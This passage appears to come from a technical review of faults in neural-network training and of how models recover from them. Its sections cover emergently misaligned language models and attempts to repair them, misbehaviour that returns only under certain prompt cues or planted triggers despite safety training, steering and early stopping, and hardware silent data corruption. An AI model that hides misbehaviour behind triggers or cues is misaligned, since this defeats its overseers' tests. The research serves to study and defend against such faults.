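The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some had not returned to the original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data on the same subject as the bad training reverses that training more effectively, while good data on another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

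The scoring method may also have made the secure-code run look better than it was. The grader does not count code as misaligned, so a model that answers ordinary questions with code gets a better score. This problem affects the health-advice run less, so its 0.5% result is more convincing. Wang and colleagues do not claim that a little fine-tuning can remove every kind of misbehaviour.

A larger comparison supports the finding that the good data need not match the bad data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 sources of bad data with 12 sources of good data in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on most of the good sources left misalignment low, whichever bad source had caused it.

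However, repair can be incomplete or make a model less useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods for making models unsafe and then safe again. Many combinations of methods restored safety only partly. In one case, repairing Llama 3.1 reduced its average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78, because the repair method weakened its ability to follow instructions. Gemma 2's usefulness hardly changed.

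### Repeated cycles of bad and good training

A single repair doesn't show whether the repaired model resists bad data as well as it did before, so in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in cycles. Some runs used bad, good and then bad data, and others used good, bad and then good data. Both datasets contained the same 6,000 financial questions, with risky answers in the bad data and safe answers in the good data.

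All runs used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter, so deleting the adapter would restore the original model exactly. Recovery fine-tuning is more useful when developers have no clean copy of the model, or when a rollback would also discard training they want to keep.

To measure behaviour, Rao and colleagues asked eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded nonsense.

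Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky answers, which sharply increased misalignment, and then on safe answers, which reduced it within about 40 examples. Misalignment stayed low even when training on risky answers resumed, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with safe answers adjusted to a similar length while preserving their meaning, the risky answers made the repaired model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

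The apparent immunity therefore depended on answer length. The effect on the speed of repair is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment "largely" disappeared after length matching, but the description of the matched runs still includes realignment soon afterwards. The experiment also does not show why length matters. Longer answers may provide more training. If safe answers have 300 tokens and risky ones 100, 40 safe examples contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. The model may also have learned to write longer, more cautious answers on any subject, which could raise its alignment score.

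OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that a short repair with either of two very different kinds of good data can change a large model's measured behaviour, but it cannot show which property of the data was responsible. The length-matched cycles are better suited to that question and also test whether earlier training changes later susceptibility, but they cover only eight questions and one much smaller model. By the sampling bound given earlier, even 400 independent answers without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.7%. The length difference arose in the financial data, so it does not refute OpenAI's result, though a similar difference could have contributed to it.

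Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of recovery in the adapter's weights. At each step, they took the directions from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 if training moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. An earlier study had linked a peak in this measure to the onset of misalignment. In the new runs, peaks appeared in both good and bad phases and did not coincide with changes in behaviour, so the measure could not show whether the model had recovered.

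### Misbehaviour that returns in certain contexts

A repaired model may still misbehave on prompts that standard tests do not include. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well on ordinary prompts and badly when a particular trigger appeared. They reported in 2024 that this misbehaviour can survive safety training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models without a planted trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Even after 10,000 good examples, models that did well on the standard questions gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding data. One such prompt was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string.

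A very simple model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its tendency to misbehave be

*a* + *bc*,

where *c* is 1 if the prompt looks like a coding task and 0 if it does not. Both weights start at 0. Training on insecure code pushes the tendency towards 1 for coding prompts. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The model now also misbehaves to some extent on ordinary prompts, which corresponds to emergent misalignment.

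Training on good conversations then pushes the tendency towards 0 for ordinary prompts. Because *c* is 0 in these examples, the gradient for *b* is also 0, so training removes *a* and leaves *b* unchanged.

| Training | *a* | *b* | Tendency on ordinary prompts | Tendency on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insecure code, then good conversations | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
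| Insecure code, then secure code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure code mixed with good conversations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a real network, no single weight is dedicated to coding prompts, and good conversations share some features with coding tasks. Still, the example reproduces several of the findings. Fine-tuning on secure code reverses the damage more fully than fine-tuning on good data about another subject, as OpenAI's experiment suggested. Mixing the good and bad data hides the misbehaviour without removing it.

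Dubiński and colleagues also tested mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. When insecure code made up as much as 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the model was instructed to write its answers as Python text, the rate was 25.0%. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered this only to 22.3%. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1's rates were 43.3% at 90% insecure code and 31.2% at 20%.

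The context can be unrelated to programming. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

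Some developers try to prevent the damage with inoculation prompting, which adds to the bad examples a statement that makes the behaviour acceptable in that setting. Dubiński and colleagues found that this also left conditional misbehaviour. Prompts similar in form to the added statement could trigger it, even if they had the opposite meaning. The misbehaviour was less frequent, but did not disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

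All these methods also reduce misbehaviour in prompts that contain the cues. Developers could do better by including the context of the original fault in both the repair data and the tests, but with real training mistakes they may not know what that context was.

### Stopping before the behaviour changes

Developers can avoid a repair if the model learns the new task before its wider behaviour changes. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a point where this was true by saving their models several times during training. They compared each checkpoint with one from a model trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can make behaviour slightly worse. They treated the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference as safe. Returning to it amounts to a rollback within the fine-tuning run.

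Seven runs on insecure code produced broad misalignment in the open models. In five of them, the safe checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the task of writing insecure code. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%, and the average over all seven was 93%. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, and its alignment then fell sharply.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate instead. The lower rate cut the alignment gap between the models trained on insecure and secure code by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

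Early stopping did not prevent misalignment in models trained on harmful medical advice. All 12 became misaligned before learning 90% of the task, on average after learning only 39%. The medical examples taught models to endanger patients, which is close to what the alignment test measures. Early stopping was more successful at preventing a loss of truthfulness, doing so in four of six cases while still letting the model learn at least 90% of the task.

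In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found it hard to teach a model the task without the side effects. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better. Early stopping therefore seems most useful when the training task is very different from the behaviour that developers want to protect.

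A checkpoint that seems safe can also contain hidden damage. Under adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

### Steering a damaged model

Developers can also correct the activations while the model runs, without changing the damaged weights. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) collected honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B before any bad fine-tuning. They used the activations in one layer to calculate a direction that separates the two kinds of answer and a boundary *m* along that direction.

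Let ρ be the position of a token's activation along this direction. If ρ is below *m*, the dishonest side of the boundary, one of their methods changes it to

ρ + 2α(*m* − ρ),

where α sets the strength. For example, if *m* is 2 and ρ is −1, a strength of 1 reflects the activation to 5, as far above the boundary as it was below. The main experiments used a strength of 4, which would move it to 23. A second method moves every activation below the boundary to the same fixed target. Neither changes activations that are already on the honest side.

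Herbster and colleagues then made the model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice and applied the correction from the undamaged model.

| Measure | Original model | After bad training | Steered to a fixed target | Steered by reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty score on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

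MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Steering raised honesty well above its original level, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers at best and regained less than a third of the lost alignment score. A model can be honest about harmful aims, so making it more honest does not necessarily restore its original behaviour.

The correction also reduced the accuracy of an undamaged model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, reflection lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.9%, and the fixed target lowered it to 65.8%. Many harmless activations lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method changed them unnecessarily. The extra running time was too small to measure reliably.

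As with range restriction for bit flips, the fault stays in the weights, so the correction has to stay on. Its advantage over recovery fine-tuning is that it needs no data about the fault. A direction from the clean model still worked after the bad training, which suggests that the training left the model's internal representation of honesty largely intact.

### Do tuned models return to their pretraining behaviour?

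Good fine-tuning may be as easy to reverse as bad fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its behaviour during alignment training, and "rebound" for the faster return to pretraining behaviour in more thoroughly aligned models.

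Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since better predictions allow shorter codes. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the fit to each older dataset gets worse roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

(size of dataset) × (loss of fit) ≈ the same value for every dataset.

They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance that worsens the fit to the pretraining data by 0.001 worsens the fit to the alignment data by about 1.

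The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together. In practice, developers pretrain a model first and then fine-tune it without most of the pretraining data. The theorem therefore doesn't directly show that a model trained this way is pulled back towards its pretrained behaviour.

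To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions to imitate the answers of later ones (forwards) and later versions to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap was widest at 0.3229 forwards against 0.2268 backwards, and narrowest at 0.1721 against 0.1719. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the models were pulled towards their earlier behaviour.

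In the rebound experiments, two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. The versions trained on more good examples started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off. In further tests, the initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Part of this pattern could arise without elasticity, because under the contraction assumption a model that starts twice as far from the solution moves twice as far in the first step. But contraction alone would not make the model with more good training end up worse, so this crossover is the more interesting result. The experiment also cannot fully distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from learning the bad examples, because both make the model's answers worse.

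Even if models are elastic, their tendency to return to earlier behaviour is not a safety mechanism, because that behaviour comes from the largest dataset. This is the pretraining text, which contains harmful material as well as good advice. Alignment training uses much less data and is easily displaced, so its effects may wear off quickly, as may those of a brief period of bad fine-tuning later. In self-stabilization terms, the model may converge reliably to a state that is not legitimate.

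Later work has extended the theory and raised doubts about how much it explains. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to individual training examples, and proposes that those with the largest gradients do most to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared emergently misaligned models with their pretrained versions. If misalignment were simply a return to pretraining, the two should score similarly on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the scores differed significantly for all seven misaligned models. On 1,414 everyday questions, they did so for three of five. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained models' scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores across questions.

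OpenAI's experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues also applied the bad training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, the model misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the version with safety training. Emergent misalignment must therefore involve more than the loss of safety training.

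In the cycling experiments, Rao and colleagues found that safe advice produced smaller gradients than risky advice, even just after a phase of risky training. This is a hint that the model needed less change to become safe again than to become risky. However, if the safe answers in these runs were longer, their length could also explain the smaller gradients, because averaging over more tokens reduces the noise in a gradient.

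## Experiments that compare disturbed and undisturbed training runs

Researchers can test whether a disturbance has lasting effects by training two copies of a network that differ only in the disturbance. In the fault-injection experiments described earlier, researchers simulated the faults and gave both copies the same starting weights, random seed and data order. In other experiments, they trained one copy on a defective machine, changed one of its weights, or blurred its training images for a while.

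The arithmetic must also be identical, which is difficult because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. If parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, even two undisturbed runs diverge.

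Researchers can fix the order, so that every difference comes from the disturbance, or repeat the healthy run to measure its normal variation, as *TrainSDC* did. For one of its models, the final losses of healthy runs differed by at most 0.0005, but losses at individual steps differed by up to 0.0093. A difference of 0.005 would therefore be within normal variation in the middle of a run but a clear sign of a fault at the end.

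### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected for silent data corruption. Some had passed earlier tests and begun to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and used a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

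Because errors accumulate, Ma and colleagues first studied them in isolation. They copied the correct values onto the defective machine after each part of every layer, so no error could reach the next part. In the forward pass, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention calculations were wrong on machine 11, compared with about 4 in a billion on machine 4. Three machines made no errors in this test. The errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were hundreds of times too large.

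In a second test, on a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the researchers let the errors spread within a training step and corrected the weights only at the end of it. They divided the norm of the difference between the two machines' gradients by the norm of the correct gradient. This ratio peaked at 5.1% on machine 11 and at between 0.2% and 3.7% on most of the other machines.

The corrections also affected how often errors occurred. Machine 14 rarely made errors in the first test, when frequent copying left its chips partly idle, but in the second test its gradients were wrong at every step. Close monitoring can therefore make a defective machine seem more reliable than it is in normal use.

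### Similar losses, different weights

In a third test, Ma and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss on every defective machine stayed nearly identical to that of its healthy counterpart, while their weights drifted steadily apart. Machine 13's weights matched its counterpart's until step 450, then quickly began to drift. Tyagi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the loss often looks normal while faults corrupt training.

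The parameter difference grew at a similar rate on most machines, although their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that the shape of the loss surface, more than the errors themselves, determines how fast the weights separate. On a sharply curved surface, training amplifies small differences, so after one error the weights keep separating even without further errors.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the error might matter so little. If training enlarged every difference by 10% per step, a difference of 0.001 would grow to 1 in about 72 steps. A difference of 0.000001, a thousand times smaller, would take about 145 steps, only 73 more.

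Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the errors push models towards different optima is less certain. The learning-rate schedule was designed for 100,000 steps, and the learning rate rose for the first 2,000, so the models were far from any optimum when the experiment ended. The parameter difference also cannot show whether two sets of weights are in different basins of attraction.

The machines stayed defective throughout the experiment, so it measured tolerance of continuing errors rather than recovery from a transient fault. To test recovery, researchers could take a model that has drifted, move it to a healthy machine, and continue training it alongside the model from the undisturbed run.

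### Fine-tuning on the same machines

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on a healthy machine with the data in a different order. The table shows how many answers differed from those of the original healthy run. It leaves out two failed runs on machine 6.

| Test | Accuracy of the healthy run | Answers changed by a different data order | Most answers changed on a defective machine |
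|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Apart from the two failed runs, hardware errors changed no more answers than a new data order did in five of the six tests. The exception was ScienceQA, where errors on six machines changed more answers than the new data order did. Ma and colleagues do not discuss this result. Two machines produced models that gave the same answers as the healthy machine's model in all six tests.

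Accuracy alone would not have shown most of these changes. On CosmosQA, the model from machine 8 scored only one percentage point below the healthy model, but 6.2% of its answers differed from the healthy model's.

On machine 6, the loss rose sharply near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored zero. Random guessing would have got some questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The model from this machine also scored zero on RACE. On machines 4 and 7, the loss spiked similarly in the middle of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, but training then stabilised and both models scored 90.3%. Recovery can therefore depend heavily on whether enough training remains after an error.

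### Checksums and a shadow replica

Since these errors often don't show up in the loss, Ma and colleagues tested whether checksums could detect them. The method calculates the sum of the entries in a matrix product in two ways and checks that the totals match. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6) gives (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The same total can be calculated from the sums of the matrix's rows, 7 and 11, as 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If a fault changes the 16 to 20, the first total becomes 33 and no longer matches the second.

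The check needs a tolerance for rounding errors. The usual formula for this tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. In 32-bit arithmetic, it detected errors frequently on only one of the 15 defective machines.

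Ma and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many errors may be too small to exceed the tolerance, or may occur outside matrix multiplications. The check also slows the chips down, which may make them produce fewer errors.

Ma and colleagues propose, but did not test, a method that uses a shadow replica. Large training runs divide each batch among groups of machines that hold copies of the same model. The shadow replica is an additional group that would repeat the work of one randomly chosen group at each step and compare the gradients. In a run with 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the computation. A group that made an error at every step would go undetected for about 100 steps on average, and one that made errors in 1% of its steps for about 10,000. A transient fault that affected a single step would escape detection 99% of the time. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute a step only after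 an alarm, whereas the shadow replica could detect errors that cause no visible symptom.

### Checking whether two networks share a basin

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed a test that reveals more than the distance between two networks. It moves in a straight line from one network's weights, *W*₁, to the other's, *W*₂, and measures the error at points along the way:

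barrier = highest error at α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂ − average error of the two networks,

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers usually take them to be in the same basin.

The loss (*w*² − 1)² from the section on convergence theory has minima at 1 and −1. Both have a loss of 0, but the loss at the midpoint is 1, so the barrier between them is 1. Between the weights 0.9 and 1, the loss rises at most negligibly above the average of the two ends, so there is no barrier.

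Frankle and colleagues trained image classifiers up to a chosen step, made two copies, and trained each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the barrier, which is how much the error rises along the straight line between the two copies' weights, and called a network stable if its barrier was below two percentage points. When they made the copies at the start of training, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, with error rising to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small network, was stable when copied after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%.

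Copies made later also have less time to separate, which could have explained the result. The researchers tested this by giving late copies of two networks the full number of training steps, and the barriers barely changed.

Training in these networks settles on a basin early, and ordinary variation in the data does not change the basin after that. This supports convergence theory's assumption of a single basin for much of training, but not for the beginning. Ma and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so it is unknown whether their drifting language models were still in the same basin as the undisturbed runs.

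### The effect of changing a single weight

A new data order disturbs every later step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead changed one copy's weights once and then trained both copies identically, which is much closer to a transient fault. Changing one weight at the start of training a ResNet-20 was enough to cause a large barrier at the end. The same changes had far less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights to cause a barrier.

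Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. If one is a copy of the other with its neurons in a different order, averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons, which can raise the error. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could. This didn't lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better match might exist.

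However, the networks performed about equally well, so an early flipped bit can change which network training produces without making it worse. This counts as performance recovery but not state recovery.

The parameter difference grew in nearly the same way whatever the size of the initial change, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' explanation of the drift, in which an error merely starts the separation. But the growth was not exponential, so the constant 10% growth in the example above is too simple.

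For language models, the parameter difference between runs is especially hard to interpret. In fine-tuned versions of BERT, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between this difference and the barrier. Longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of five language tasks, the BERT model pretrained longest had the largest barriers.

### Temporary deficits with lasting effects

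Bad data can do more lasting harm than a changed weight. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred photographs, then for 160 epochs (passes through the data) on sharp ones. They blurred each photograph by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp images.

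The impaired network was trained on as many sharp images as the healthy one, so a lack of good data cannot explain the difference. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its initial value after 60 epochs, but this decay cannot fully explain the difference either, because the impairment also appeared with a constant learning rate.

In another experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs and began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training. The contraction bound would suggest the opposite, because it assumes that training always returns to the same solution. Early blur seems to change which solution training can reach.

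The type of disturbance mattered as much as its timing.

| Temporary disturbance early in training | Result after training on normal data |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Large lasting impairment |
| Random noise instead of images | Smaller lasting impairment |
| Images upside down | Quick recovery |
| Labels of the classes exchanged | Quick recovery |

Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns, wrongly, that images have no fine details. Training on noise does less harm because the network learns nothing about images from it. If the classes swap labels, the network can still learn useful features and later only has to connect them to different answers. Networks may therefore recover more easily from a period of consistently wrong labels than from one of degraded inputs, at least in image classification.

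The researchers used Fisher information to estimate how strongly the network's output depends on the weights in each layer. In a network trained only on sharp images, the output depended most on the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it depended most on the upper layers, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even when training continued with sharp images. When the blur ended earlier, the layers could partly reorganise. Total Fisher information rose early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar course. This correlation does not prove that the fall in Fisher information prevents recovery.

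The damage grew gradually with the length of the blur, so the researchers doubt that blur simply traps the network in one bad basin. If it did, they would expect the network either to escape completely or to remain at the same low accuracy. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) also reports lasting impairment from temporary blur, with greater impairment in deeper networks.

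### How loss of plasticity could block repair

Recovery fine-tuning works only if the network can still learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a network improves on new data after a fixed amount of training. This differs from forgetting, since a network can remember old material well and still learn new material slowly.

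The researchers trained eight language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters (excluding word embeddings), on eight languages in turn. Each language had 5 billion tokens, and the cycle repeated up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell and discarded the copy.

At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model learned it more slowly. The slowdown began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million parameters. The optimizer started afresh with each language, so running averages from earlier languages cannot have caused the slowdown. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so sudden changes of data are not necessary for the loss.

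For a model with *P* parameters, the decline began after approximately

*T* = 1.3 × 10^−5 × *P*^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. The changes were also small. The largest model, for example, improved by a little over 1.5% before its decline began.

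The cause of the decline is still unclear. In one model, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer became almost inactive. In others, some attention heads concentrated on very few tokens or spread their attention almost evenly over all of them. Weights also tended to grow. None of these changes matched the decline in every model.

Loss of plasticity could slow repair or prevent it. Suppose each step of recovery fine-tuning normally removes 1% of the remaining distance to the solution. Reducing that distance to a tenth then takes about 230 steps. If lost plasticity lowers the rate to 0.5% per step, it takes about 460, and stopping after 230 would leave the repair incomplete.

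An inactive neuron can be impossible to repair by training alone. Suppose a fault changes a ReLU neuron's bias to −1,000. If its weighted inputs never add up to more than 1,000, the neuron outputs 0 for every example, and the gradients for its weights and bias are also 0, even on good data. Some methods reset such neurons to new random weights, which would let them learn again but would not restore their old function.

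These examples show how repair could fail, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not damage their models or try to repair them. A twin experiment could test for such a failure by training the disturbed model and its undisturbed twin on the same new data after their losses had become equal. If the disturbed model learned more slowly, the fault would have left damage that did not appear in the loss.

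### Which kinds of recovery twin runs can detect

Twin runs can establish state recovery with certainty if researchers compare the optimizer state as well as the weights. They are also a good test of performance recovery, because the undisturbed run shows what the loss would have been at the same step without the fault.

| What researchers compare | What a match shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
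| All stored numbers, bit by bit | State recovery | Errors that both runs share |
| Loss or accuracy | Performance recovery | Different weights and individual answers |
| Error on the line between the weights | Probably the same basin | Different answers to some inputs |
| Answers to individual questions | The same behaviour on those questions | Behaviour in untested situations |

Behavioural recovery is the hardest to detect, because the undisturbed run shows what the model would have done without the fault, not what the developers intended. If both runs use the same bad data, they can match perfectly while both misbehave. When the fault is in the data, the undisturbed run therefore has to train on good data. Neither study of defective or disturbed language-model runs tested for harmful behaviour, and Ma and colleagues' multiple-choice questions would be unlikely to reveal it.

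Requiring the disturbed and undisturbed models to give identical answers would also be too strict. Training the undisturbed model with a new data order changed more than half of its answers on MathQA, but its accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Researchers can instead train several undisturbed models with different data orders and check whether the disturbed model's results fall within their range. To show that behaviour has recovered, they would also have to test the intended behaviour directly.

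## Faults and recoveries reported by developers

Developers who train a large model rarely have a fault-free run of the same model to compare it with, so they must judge from the loss, a few tests and the state of their machines whether a fault has occurred and whether their repair has worked. Their published records show that they can restore a crashed training run almost completely, often within minutes. Silent errors take much longer to find. When a mistake changed a model's behaviour, developers have usually offered little evidence of recovery beyond returning to an older version.

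### How often hardware fails

One of the most detailed public records is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models. Meta trained the largest of them, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Operators had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. (Other papers often quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 stops, including planned ones and software bugs.)

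Based on the counts in Meta's table, GPU problems caused 268 of the unexpected stops. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times during the period, because software handled the other failures.

*Gemini* (2023) estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of Google's largest models every week or two. For a later model, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware errors. In a run of 100,000 steps, that would mean 250 repeated steps and 15 hardware errors. Most alarms were false, but each false alarm added little more than one step of work. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take Google many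 hours, and it then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps.

The newest figures come from the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe Aegis, a system that checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training. To save memory, training often discards activations and computes them again for the backward pass. Aegis compares short fingerprints of the original and recomputed activations, which should match exactly. It also applies checksums to matrix multiplications, using the 32-bit sums inside the chip. This avoids much of the rounding error that caused false alarms when Ma and colleagues tried checksums in bfloat16.

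Aegis detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. At this rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. Aegis slowed training by 0.86%.

ByteDance found nearly twice as many incidents per GPU-hour as Meta, but the two companies counted different things. All six of Meta's incidents interrupted training, whereas 15 of ByteDance's 18 did not. Meta may therefore have had other errors that nobody noticed.

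### Faults that come back

Very few of these incidents seem to have been transient faults. All 18 incidents that Aegis found recurred on the same GPUs, after anything from seconds to days. Lei and colleagues call them permanent, but they are intermittent in the sense used here. When the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one defective GPU, only one run produced a different loss. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, then produced errors again a month later.

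*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over time, which the researchers attribute to wear. Across all of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from about one in 100 million to all of them.

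Lei and colleagues found no one-off errors of the kind cosmic rays cause, although comparing duplicate calculations could have revealed them. This suggests such errors are comparatively rare in training, but Aegis did not check every calculation.

Faults from an intermittent defect stop only when operators find and remove the chip, but standard diagnostic tests often miss it. One ByteDance team reported that Nvidia's diagnostic tool found 70% of the GPUs that had silent errors. Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests miss more than 60%, and in the study by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's tests identified only two of eight defective machines. Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to strict tests that these GPUs had already passed before entering service, which left only hard-to-detect defects.

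### Rollback step by step

Suppose that a training program saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and a machine fails at step 10,070. A full rollback then proceeds as follows:

1. The program stops the job on all machines, because each step needs results from every one of them.
2. Operators or a diagnostic program find the faulty machine and remove it.
3. A replacement machine joins, and all machines load the weights and optimizer state from step 10,000.
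4. The program also restores the random number generators and the position in the training data. Without the data position, it might skip the 70 batches after the checkpoint.
5. Training repeats the 70 lost steps and continues.

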